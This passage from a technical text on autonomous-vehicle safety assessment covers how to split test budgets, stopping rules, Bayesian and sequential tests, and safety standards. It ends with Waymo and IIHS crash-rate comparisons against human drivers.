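The variability of ordinary driving is harder to estimate. A pilot of 5,000 ordinary situations has a 99.5% chance of containing no failures, in which case the estimated standard deviation would be zero and the formula would assign no further tests to 99% of real driving. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) describes the same problem in experiments that compare a treatment with a control. In simulations based on four field experiments, relying on estimates from a 30-person pilot made the average loss of precision infinite in six of nine cases. Yamin recommends moving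 away from a cautious default only as far as the pilot justifies, by considering every level of variability that the pilot has not ruled out. For *n* total observations, a pilot of about *n*^(2/3) is reasonable, or 10,000 out of a million.

A pilot can mislead even when its results vary. In *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, Cai and Rafi (2022) calculate that with normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, Neyman allocation does worse than an equal split unless one group's standard deviation is at least 1.43 times the other's. The problem is worse when outcomes include rare extreme values, such as an occasional crash in a long series of passes.

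An equal split is not always a safe default either. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of a language model's answers, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points under an equal split, 2.5 when each group's share of the checks matched its size, and 2.4 under Neyman allocation with the true variances. The equal split did worst because it wasted checks on tiny groups. In the driving example, it works well because the small group fails 1,000 times as often.

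Testers can also adjust the split as results arrive. The method in *TS-Neyman* (2026) starts with a few tests in every stratum. Before each further test, a program randomly draws a standard deviation for each stratum that is plausible given the results so far, then applies the rule of largest reduction. It can still draw a high value for a stratum with no failures and so give it more tests. For ordinary driving, existing road logs may be a better source than any pilot, since they can cover millions of situations at little extra cost.

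### Where the next test prevents the most harm

For fault-finding, the corresponding rule is to spend the next dollar where it removes the most expected harm. The marginal return on a test is

(chance that it leads to a repair) × (harm the repair would prevent) / (cost)

In the two-stratum example, suppose each stratum's failures come from a single fault and all failures are equally harmful. The first test of an unusual situation is 1,000 times as likely to reveal a fault as the first test of ordinary driving, and the repair prevents ten times as many failures, so the expected benefit is about 10,000 times as high. This benefit falls with each further test, because an earlier one may already have found the fault, but it reaches the level of ordinary driving only after about 9,200 tests. A team with 9,000 tests should therefore use all of them on unusual situations to repair faults, but only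 24% of them to estimate risk.

Rare cases do not always deserve this priority. The following example uses invented figures for a fleet that will drive 500 million miles in its lifetime. Each death is valued at $10 million, the order of magnitude American regulators use.

| | Clips mirrors when merging | Scrapes a parade float | Drives in front of a train when crossing lights have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
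| Failures if the fault is present | 1 per million miles | 1 per billion miles | 1 per billion miles |
| Expected failures in the fleet's lifetime | 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm per failure | $10,000 | $10,000 | $30 million |
| Expected harm if the fault is present | $5 million | $5,000 | $15 million |
| Chance that $100,000 of testing leads to a repair | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Harm prevented per dollar | $10 | 2.5 cents | $75 |

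The team should not test for the parade float. Doing so would cost 40 times as much as the harm it is likely to prevent, and the same money would do 400 times as much good if spent on merging. The train case is just as rare as the parade float, but it is so severe that the next dollar is best spent testing for it. Frankl and colleagues left severity out of their main model and suggested applying the model separately to failures at each severity level.

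Returns change as testing proceeds. The 20% chance of finding the merging fault might combine a 40% chance that the fault exists with a 50% chance that $100,000 of testing would find it if it does. If the first $100,000 of testing doesn't find it, the chance that the fault exists falls to 25%, and the return on the next $100,000 falls from $10 to $6.25 per dollar. If the team finds and repairs the fault, further testing for it returns almost nothing beyond checking the repair.

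A larger budget also justifies more attention to rarer faults. Suppose each test has a 30% chance of triggering one of two faults, and testers can choose how to divide that chance between the faults. One fault occurs ten times as often in use as the other. Frankl and colleagues' formula assigns the more frequent fault all of that chance if there is only one test, 86% of it with ten tests, and 53% with 100. With many tests, testers will almost certainly find the frequent fault anyway, so extra effort is more useful on the rare one.

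The operational profile is uncertain, especially before release. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) argues that developers should choose which parts of a program to test by their effect on reliability in use, while allowing for that uncertainty. For example, how much a robotaxi company gains from testing in snow before entering a snowy city depends on how often it expects to drive in snow.

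### Tests that could change a decision

A test can also be valuable without revealing a fault, if the result might change what someone does. The value of information is decision theorists' term for the expected improvement in the decision, before subtracting the cost of the test.

Suppose a company believes there is an 80% chance that its car is acceptably safe. Releasing a safe car would be worth $50 million, and releasing an unsafe one would cost $150 million, including the value placed on injuries. Releasing the car now is therefore worth $10 million on average. If the company first runs a test that 90% of safe cars and 20% of unsafe ones would pass, and releases the car only if it passes, the average rises to $30 million, so the test is worth up to $20 million. A test that safe and unsafe cars are equally likely to pass is worth nothing, however many miles it covers.

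How to split a test budget between common and rare situations depends partly on which tests could change the decision. If millions of logged miles already put the failure rate in ordinary driving well below its limit, more ordinary driving is unlikely to change it. Fewer tests at night in heavy rain might change it, if nobody knows how the car performs in those conditions.

*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) treats testing as a series of decisions in which a manufacturer chooses how far to drive each quarter. The manufacturer is rewarded for showing with enough confidence that the car is safe and penalized for every hazardous event. A program works backwards from the last quarter to find the best amount of testing for each possible record of miles and events. If proof of safety is worth as much as avoiding five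 events, and the record so far is one event per 100,000 miles, planning more than 500,000 miles for the last quarter can never be worthwhile.

The calculation includes the harm that road tests cause, which a simple cost comparison could miss. However, the reward depends only on proving safety, so a test that exposed a dangerous car would earn the manufacturer nothing, although it would be very valuable to the public. Morton and colleagues also assume that the tests cover the whole ODD evenly, so their model determines how much to test but not how to divide the testing.

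### How standards match effort to consequences

Safety standards allocate effort more coarsely, by grading each function according to the harm its failure could do. Developers of higher-graded functions must do more work, including more thorough testing.

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Developers choose a level according to how much risk the safety function must remove. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the chance of failure per demand must be below one in 10 at SIL 1 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4. By the rule of three, supporting these limits takes about 30 and 30,000 failure-free demands. A function that operates continuously must fail less than once per 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and once per 100 million hours at SIL 4. Higher levels also call for stricter development methods and assessors who are more independent of the developers. At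 SIL 4, for example, the standard highly recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to specify software and prove properties of it.

**ISO 26262** grades malfunctions in road vehicles from automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) A to D, with D the strictest. Developers score the severity of the possible injury from 1 to 3, exposure to situations where the injury could happen from 1 to 4, and the difficulty of avoiding it from 1 to 3. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. For example, a steering failure that is probably fatal, hard to control and possible during most driving scores 10. If the same failure were dangerous only in situations that make up less than 1% of driving time, exposure would fall from 4 to 2 and the level from D to B. Because each step down in exposure is roughly a tenfold reduction,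 adding the scores works rather like multiplying probabilities in the marginal-return formula. Developers of a driverless car cannot count on an occupant to regain control, which can raise the level.

**Aviation** uses design assurance levels from A to E, based on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for level A, where failure could be catastrophic, 26 for level D, where the effect would be minor, and none for level E. Higher levels also require more thorough tests. Suppose a program acts only if three conditions are all true. At level C, one test in which the program acts is enough. Level B also requires a test in which it doesn't act. Level A also requires showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four tests in total. ISO 26262 highly recommends this level A coverage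 at ASIL D.

These schemes help keep developers from neglecting a severe failure just because it is rare. This protection is strongest in aviation, where rarity alone does not reduce the software work. The schemes are less helpful for deciding which traffic situations to test. They fit neural networks poorly, since a single input can run every line of a network's code without revealing much about what the network has learned. A developer who completes all the work for a level has good reason to expect fewer faults, but has not measured how often the system fails.

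### Unknown hazards and unequal risks

All the formulas in this section need an estimated failure rate, and nobody can estimate one for a hazard nobody has thought of. A team that treats a missing estimate as zero will run no tests that could prove the estimate wrong. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios to meet the acceptance criteria too, and one method it recommends is exploring real traffic.

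The Good-Turing estimate can help the team decide how much of the budget to spend on this exploration. In the earlier example, about one in 2,500 future situations would be of a type not yet recorded. If the car failed in 1% of them, they would cause four failures per million situations, compared with 11 from all the known situations in the two-stratum example. That would justify a substantial effort, but the 1% is a guess, and the team cannot specify tests for types it has not identified. To find them, it has to drive in new places and conditions, or ask people who did not build the system to look for problems.

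A second objection is that expected harm does not reflect who suffers it. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, and a car is 20 times as likely to hit a wheelchair user as any other pedestrian. Wheelchair users would suffer only about 2% of pedestrian collisions, so a team that ranked problems by marginal return might put this one near the bottom. This is one way a test plan can leave Koopman's risk hot spots in place.

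A minimum number of tests for each group would prevent this. To show at 95% confidence that the car hits a wheelchair user in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters, the team needs about 30,000 encounters without a collision, however small the group is. Road tests would need 30 million encounters with pedestrians to include 30,000 with wheelchair users, so most of the tests with wheelchair users would have to take place in simulation or on a track. The money spent on these tests might prevent more injuries elsewhere. Developers who still set a minimum may be giving up some reduction in total harm so that a small group does not bear a much higher risk than everyone else.

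## Stopping rules and the value of earlier evidence

A stopping rule determines when to end testing and what to conclude. In the zero-failure road test, for example, developers reject the vehicle at the first death and accept it after 275 million miles without one. "Test until the result looks good" is not a stopping rule in this sense, because no result would lead the testers to conclude that the vehicle had failed.

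### Extending a failed test

A vehicle with exactly the highest acceptable rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, has a 5% chance of passing the 275-million-mile test. If someone dies, the developers might switch to the 435-million-mile plan, which allows one death, and after a second death to the 578-million-mile plan, which allows two. Each plan alone would pass this vehicle 5% of the time, but switching between them gives it several chances. Its overall chance of passing rises to 7.6% with one extension and 9.4% with two. If the developers could extend the test forever, the vehicle would be certain to pass, because a lucky stretch would eventually make its record look good enough. Betschinske and colleagues call extending a test after a failure optional stopping, and they rule it out for fixed tests for this reason.

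Repeating the whole test causes the same problem. A vehicle with a 5% chance of passing each time has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

### Sequential tests

A sequential test lets testers check the results continuously, because its rules for stopping already allow for repeated checks. The best known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The testers choose two failure rates to compare: the limit *A* and a lower rate *r*₁ that they hope the vehicle achieves. After *d* miles and *k* failures, they calculate how many times more probable that record is at the lower rate than at the limit:

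(*r*₁/*A*)^*k* × exp((*A* − *r*₁)*d*)

They accept the vehicle when this ratio rises to (1 − β)/α and reject it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the risk of accepting a vehicle at the limit and β is the risk of rejecting one that achieves the lower rate. Wald's boundaries are approximate, so the actual risks differ slightly from the chosen ones.

Suppose the limit is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the lower rate is half that, α is 5% and β is 20%. The testers then accept at a ratio of 16 and reject at about 0.21. The ratio starts at 1, doubles with every 127 million miles without a death, and halves with every death. A vehicle with no deaths is therefore accepted after four doublings, or 509 million miles.

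| Deaths so far | Accept at (million miles) | Reject if the latest death came before (million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 509 | Not possible |
| 1 | 636 | Not possible |
| 2 | 763 | Not possible |
| 3 | 890 | 96 |
| 4 | 1,017 | 223 |
| 5 | 1,145 | 350 |

Testing a vehicle twice as safe as the limit would lead to a decision after about 1.2 billion miles on average. The fixed plan that gives such a vehicle an 80% chance of passing takes about 1.8 billion miles.

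Even with no failures, the sequential test takes 509 million miles, compared with 275 million for the zero-failure test. To get below 275 million, the testers would have to accept at least a 78% chance of rejecting a vehicle twice as safe as required, which is also the chance that such a vehicle fails the zero-failure test. Betschinske and colleagues make a similar calculation at 99% confidence for a vehicle that has had one failure, and find that β would have to exceed about 92%. They see the main benefit of sequential testing as being able to continue after failures without starting again.

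The 5% guarantee also requires that neither of the two rates be higher than the acceptable rate. Betschinske and colleagues point out that an earlier proposal for driver-assistance systems broke this condition by comparing a barely acceptable system with a worse one. This shortened the test, but the chance of passing an unacceptable system could then exceed the stated risk.

The test also has a practical weakness when used for deaths, because it assumes that the vehicle keeps driving unchanged after someone dies, and its developers would almost certainly change it. It suits less serious events, such as needless braking, for which developers may be willing to leave the software unchanged until the test ends.

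### Credit for earlier evidence

The statistical tests described so far use none of what the developers knew before the first mile of testing. Bayesian statistics lets the assessor include that knowledge as a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update the prior as results arrive.

A simple choice is an exponential prior worth *b* failure-free miles. It represents the beliefs of someone who at first considered every failure rate equally likely and then watched the vehicle drive *b* miles without a failure. After *d* more failure-free miles, the probability that the rate is below the limit *A* is

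1 − exp(−*A*(*b* + *d*))

The required distance therefore falls by exactly *b*, so a credit of 100 million miles reduces it from 275 million to 175 million. An assessor who gives this credit believes, before any test driving, that the vehicle has a 66% chance of meeting the limit, so the developers need evidence that justifies this belief.

Simulation could provide earlier evidence, but 100 million simulated miles count as much as 100 million real ones only if the simulator produces fatal situations as often as real traffic does. An earlier model's record could also be used, but it counts in full only if the new model is no worse. ISO 21448 allows developers to reduce road testing by using expert knowledge of similar systems. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard way to turn such knowledge into a prior, and they recommend starting without any credit for it until a standard method exists.

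Even a prior meant to express ignorance can reduce the required distance. Statisticians often use Jeffreys' prior when they want the data to dominate the result. It gives low failure rates more weight than the equal-likelihood prior does, which reduces the required distance to 176 million miles. A developer could therefore drive about 100 million fewer miles, without any additional evidence, by choosing a different standard prior.

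Earlier evidence can also lengthen a test. Morton and colleagues represent it with a gamma distribution, which lets the assessor set both the expected failure rate and the uncertainty about it. Suppose the earlier evidence is equivalent to nine failures over a distance in which a vehicle with the maximum acceptable failure rate would average ten. That is slightly better than required, but the vehicle now needs about 406 million failure-free miles, because the evidence makes a rate well below the maximum unlikely.

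Statisticians disagree about whether optional stopping matters in a Bayesian test. Once the assessor has chosen a prior, the updated probability depends only on the record, not on why the testers stopped. But that probability is only as reliable as the prior. A regulator who wants to limit how often unsafe vehicles pass must still account for when the testers would have stopped if the results had been different.

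### Continuing after a failure and a repair

In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) considered what to require after software fails a test and engineers repair the fault. Their example was software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, for which the assessor needed 99% confidence that it would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Reaching that confidence takes 4,602 demands without a failure if the assessor starts by considering every failure probability equally likely.

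One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This ignores the earlier failure as well as the earlier successes, so it may be less cautious than it seems. A failure on the first demand, for example, is evidence against the quality of the software and perhaps against the team that wrote it.

Littlewood and Wright compared two rules that use the whole test record. One keeps the original requirement of 99% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000. The other requires a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. Both rules require 4,602 demands if no failure occurs, but they require different numbers after a failure.

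| Demand on which the first test fails | Further failure-free demands under the confidence rule | Under the prediction rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

After a late failure, the confidence rule makes the next test shorter than the first, while the prediction rule always makes it longer. The difference comes from the 1% of doubt that remains after 99% confidence. The confidence rule ignores how far the failure probability might exceed one in 1,000, although some higher values would be disastrous. The prediction rule takes this into account. Littlewood and Wright preferred it for safety-critical systems because users care about how the system will perform.

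The prediction rule also largely removes the problem of optional stopping. Suppose the software's failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 demands and repairs don't improve it. Under the confidence rule, its chance of having passed rises from 1% in the first test to 1.6% by the second and about 2% by the third. Under the prediction rule, that chance stays at about 1.05% however many times the testers continue.

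Both rules assume that a repair leaves the failure probability unchanged. This is cautious if the repair works, since the developers get no credit for it, but not if the repair introduces a worse fault. Littlewood and Wright acknowledged that they had no model for that case.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can seldom justify a complete probability distribution for a failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* gives a more realistic example, in which an assessor might have 80% confidence, from experience of similar projects, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many priors fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim, so the result does not overstate confidence, whichever of these priors is right.

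In their 2020 paper on road testing, Zhao and colleagues applied the method to autonomous vehicles. The assessor has to supply three numbers:

- an engineering goal ε, for example a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers
- the confidence θ, before road testing, that the vehicle meets this goal
- a lowest possible death rate, since even perfect software cannot prevent every fatal tyre or engine failure. Zhao and colleagues used one death per million billion miles.

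They proved that the least favourable prior puts all of the assessor's belief on just two rates, one that meets the goal and one that does not. If nobody has died, these are the goal itself and the limit *p* that the assessor wants to rule out. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the vehicle is within the limit are then at least

θ/(1 − θ) × exp((*p* − ε)*n*)

To be 95% confident that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers, an assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. An assessor with 90% prior confidence starts at 9 to 1 and needs 69 million miles to reach those odds, while one with 10% prior confidence starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles. The method gives the usual 275 million miles when prior confidence is about 50%.

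To get the large saving in the first case, the assessor must be 90% sure, before any road testing, that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple safety subsystems without machine learning could support such a belief, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. They acknowledge, however, that how to justify beliefs this strong is still an open problem. Also, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

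With 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, nearly four times the 435 million that the usual calculation gives. This is because the least favourable prior now assumes that a vehicle that meets the goal has the lowest possible death rate, which makes a death almost conclusive evidence that the vehicle doesn't meet it. Nobody can check what that lowest rate should be, yet raising it to one death per trillion miles would cut the required distance to about 920 million miles.

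The quality of the records matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override the car's driving plan. It can make two kinds of error: intervening when there is no danger, and failing to intervene when there is. A detailed log might show two errors of each kind in 50,000 decisions, while a coarse log would show only the total of four. Salako and Muhammad found that even a deliberately cautious calculation from coarse records can give dangerously optimistic results. For instance, if the assessor expected one kind of error to be almost impossible, two examples of it should greatly reduce confidence in the monitor, but the assessor couldn't identify them from the coarse log.

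Assuming that test results are independent can also produce too much confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) found that if results might depend on one another, a very long run without failures can eventually reduce the confidence an assessor can justify. This is because an unreliable system whose failures come in clusters can also have long runs without failures.

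### When further testing is worth its cost

Another kind of stopping rule compares the benefits of more testing with its costs. Morton and colleagues describe one that Chávez developed for commercial software. It uses an estimate of how fast testers are finding bugs and compares the cost of fixing them before release with the cost of fixing them later, which includes unhappy customers and lost market share.

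The same idea applies to vehicles. Take the heavy-tailed system described earlier, whose expected failure rate after *t* test miles is about 10/*t* per mile. Suppose that testing costs $5 a mile, each failure after release does $100,000 of harm on average, and the fleet will drive 500 million miles. The total cost is lowest at 10 million test miles. By then the developers have spent $50 million and can expect 500 failures after release, which would do another $50 million of harm. Another million miles of testing would cost $5 million but prevent only about $4.5 million of harm.

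Developers following this rule would release a vehicle that fails once per million miles. If the acceptance criterion were one failure per 10 million miles, testing would have to continue to 100 million miles, regardless of the financial comparison. The calculation also leaves out the harm that human drivers cause while testing continues, which could justify stopping earlier.

Morton and colleagues' test-planning model, described earlier, omits the cost of testing and harm after release, but it can help a manufacturer decide whether to continue testing after bad results. If the observed event rate is already above the limit and the manufacturer cares only about the next quarter, further testing is worthwhile only if proof at 95% confidence is worth at least as much as avoiding 1,800 hazardous events. For proof at 99% confidence, the figure is 25,200 events. No responsible manufacturer would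 accept either exchange if the events were deaths.

A manufacturer that plans over several quarters may have better reasons to continue testing, particularly if it has little data or expects the vehicle to improve. In the model, the recommended amount of testing is highest for vehicles with a low observed event rate and a short record, because testing has a good chance of proving them safe.

### Evidence from before a change

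All these rules assume that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same, but developers update the software, fit new sensors and enter new cities. A software update can change how often the vehicle fails in a given situation, and a new sensor can change everything the software perceives. A new city changes how often each situation arises.

The strict position is that any change to the software makes earlier miles useless as evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests supporting a reliability claim use the same version of the software. This is reasonable because, as Betschinske and colleagues note, even a small change can greatly alter a system's behaviour. But if the operator of the imaginary fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, which drives 50 million miles a year, updates the software every month, each version drives only about 4 million miles. That is enough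 to show at best that failures occur less than once per 1.4 million miles. Showing a death rate as low as that of human drivers would take five and a half years without an update.

The lenient position is to add the miles from all versions together, which can hide a danger introduced by the latest update. If earlier versions drove 200 million miles without a particular failure and the latest has driven 4 million, also without one, the rule of three gives a combined rate below one per 68 million miles. But if the update had raised the true rate to one per 4 million miles, the new version would still have a 37% chance of having no failures so far.

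How much earlier evidence still counts after an update should depend on what the update changed. Correcting a map label should not erase years of evidence, but not all of that evidence should still apply when the driving network is retrained. There are several methods for estimating how much evidence should carry over.

### Reliability growth models

Reliability growth models describe how failures become rarer as developers repair faults, and project the trend forward. Zhao and colleagues applied eight of them to 51 months of Waymo's test data from California, in which human drivers took over from the system 528 times. These events are called disengagements. Because Waymo had published only monthly totals, Zhao and colleagues placed the disengagements at random points within each month.

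After each disengagement, Zhao and colleagues used every model to predict how far the cars would drive before the next one, then compared the predictions with the actual distances. If a model is well calibrated, half the actual distances should fall below its predicted median, a tenth below its predicted 10th percentile, and so on. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Correcting them for their past errors removed most of the bias and brought most of the predictions close together, with medians of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

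The method works for disengagements because there are hundreds of them, but it cannot show that the latest version is safe. An update might greatly increase the failure rate, but the prediction would not change until the next failure, which could be years later for a failure that occurs once per 100 million miles. A falling disengagement rate may also mean only that test drivers have become less ready to intervene. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend growth models for planning tests and perhaps for forming prior beliefs, but not for deciding whether a vehicle meets a very strict safety requirement.

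### Showing that the new version is no worse

Developers can carry over much more evidence if they can show that a change made the vehicle safer. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) worked out how much more in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. Their condition, unconditional improvement, is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one with probability φ, however safe the old one really was.

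An independent safety monitor that can stop the car is a good example. If the monitor works as intended, the new car fails only in situations where the old one would also have failed. The remaining doubt, 1 − φ, covers mistakes in the design or the analysis.

If the old version has a very long failure-free record, the formula for the new version's odds is the same as before, with φ in place of θ. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that the new version meets the engineering goal and 90% confident that the change was an improvement. The new version then needs about 275 million miles without a death if the assessor ignores the old record, but as few as 69 million if the assessor uses it. If the assessor used the old record and were 95% confident of the improvement, the new version would need almost none.

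If the assessor holds a slightly weaker belief, a longer failure-free record for the old version can lower confidence in the new one. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure overall that the new version is no worse, but does not claim to be that sure for every possible level of the old version's true safety. In one example from earlier work, confidence in the new version rose until the old one had completed about 500 million demands without a failure, and then began to fall. Under the weaker belief, all the doubt could lie in the case where the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is not, and that case becomes more probable as the old version's record improves.

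The assumption of unconditional improvement is hard to justify for a retrained neural network, because retraining may fix some failures and introduce others. Developers could still use the method for added safety channels and some limited repairs, but those may be a small share of the changes to a modern ADS.

### A horizon for safe operation

An assessor can also make a more modest claim about how much further a fleet can drive before its chance of a mishap exceeds an accepted level. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates this distance and calls it the confidence horizon. The horizon grows as the fleet operates safely.

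An example of conservative Bayesian reasoning shows why this is easier. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a vehicle's driving software will practically never cause a serious crash, and has no view about the crash rate if that is wrong. After 10 million miles without such a crash, the chance of completing another 10 million is at least 97%, even in the least favourable case, because a high crash rate would probably have caused a crash already and a low one adds little risk over the next 10 million miles. For Littlewood and Strigini's assessor, who starts in complete ignorance, the chance would be only 50%.

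The horizon is a distance, so a larger fleet reaches it sooner. A fleet of 200 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would drive the next 10 million miles in a year, while a fleet of 1,000 would take about ten weeks. Bishop and colleagues use this relationship to limit how fast a fleet may grow. The method still assumes a constant chance of a mishap, so an operator that updates its software before reaching the horizon also has to show that the new version is no worse.

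### Moving to a new city

Insurers face a similar problem when they set a price for a robotaxi service in a city where it has never operated. Their traditional solution is credibility weighting, which combines a group's own record with the average for all groups. The weight on the group's own record is

*Z* = *w*/(*w* + *K*)

where *w* is the amount of experience. *K* is larger when results within a group vary a lot by chance, and smaller when the groups really differ.

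*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied this to 648 reported Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles, from June 2025 to April 2026. The data cover crashes of all kinds, including minor ones.

| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own record | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
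| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The overall rate was 5.59 crashes per million miles. These weights imply that a city needs about 56 million miles before its own record counts for as much as the average in its estimate. Austin's high rate therefore has little effect on its estimate. Giving it little weight is sensible if the rate is partly due to chance, but it could delay finding a real local problem.

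Jang also tested the lenient position by predicting each city's crashes from the other three cities' data. Treating all miles as interchangeable gave very poor predictions, especially for Phoenix. Models that allowed for differences between cities did far better, with a total log-likelihood of about −28 to −30, compared with −133 for the model that didn't (closer to zero is better).

A more elaborate version gives more weight to evidence from similar cities. A neural network learns to measure similarity from road layouts, population, land use and human crash records. By this measure, Boston resembles San Francisco, while Denver resembles Austin and Phoenix. With only four cities, the learned measure predicted no better than ignoring similarity, and Jang estimates that reliably detecting an advantage would take about 12 cities.

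The predictions for new cities are correspondingly imprecise. For Miami, the model's 95% range runs from 0.05 to 11 crashes per million miles, a factor of about 250. The central estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver lie between 0.7 and 1.2, less than half the lowest rate among the four existing cities. This is probably because the predictions leave out the effect of the main software version, which multiplies the crash rate by about six in the fitted model. An insurer that relied on the central estimates could charge far too little.

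Local driving quickly narrows the range. After a first million miles in Miami with no crashes, the central estimate would fall from 0.7 to 0.3 crashes per million miles, while three crashes would raise it to 2.1. A few million local miles can replace much of the evidence from elsewhere when estimating the rate of all crashes. Fatal crashes are so rare that estimates for a new city would have to rely on evidence from elsewhere for years.

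## What driverless mileage has shown so far

Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. That is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test would need if no one died during it. It is enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on serious injuries, and nearly enough for a first comparison on deaths.

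### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its crash record on a data hub, along with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had 0.01 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles, 95% fewer than the estimated 0.21 for human drivers. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. The counts include crashes that other people caused.

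These percentages imply that Waymo had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The table gives the numbers for each city, calculated from the published rates.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Reduction in all injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | 90% |
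| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 58 | 3 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but it is enough to show a reduction because the expected number is so much larger. Under the Poisson model, a fleet with three serious crashes could plausibly have a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. If the human benchmark is right, Waymo's true reduction would then be between 85% and 99%. The Atlanta result is weak evidence by itself because human drivers would have a 15% chance of no serious crashes over such a short distance.

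The count of serious crashes could still rise. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only if the police did so in their report, and it marks the case as unknown if it has not obtained that report. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human figures come from police crash reports and official traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where the company has driven relatively little. They then make three adjustments.

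The first adjustment is for location. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, where robotaxis do much of their driving. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their average is 1.6 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi that drives 80% of its miles downtown should be compared with 3.4, the rate human drivers would have if they also drove 80% of their miles there.

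Waymo also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. When two human drivers collide, both have been in a crash, and both contribute miles to the total. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing the number of crashes by total miles would understate the human crash rate by about 44% in a comparison with a single fleet.

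Waymo's last adjustment raises the human injury-crash rate by nearly half to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not corrected for underreporting, so those comparisons probably understate Waymo's reductions slightly.

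Some differences between Waymo's miles and human miles remain. For example, crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot match the miles by time of day because the traffic data are annual averages.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. It draws on the crash reports that companies must file under an NHTSA order, which include trivial events such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. After removing duplicates and irrelevant cases, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of them, including 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars.

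Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Austin was the exception, with a crash rate 3% higher than human drivers'. However, Waymo had only two such crashes there, in just over half a million miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's cars have since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and the data hub now shows 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

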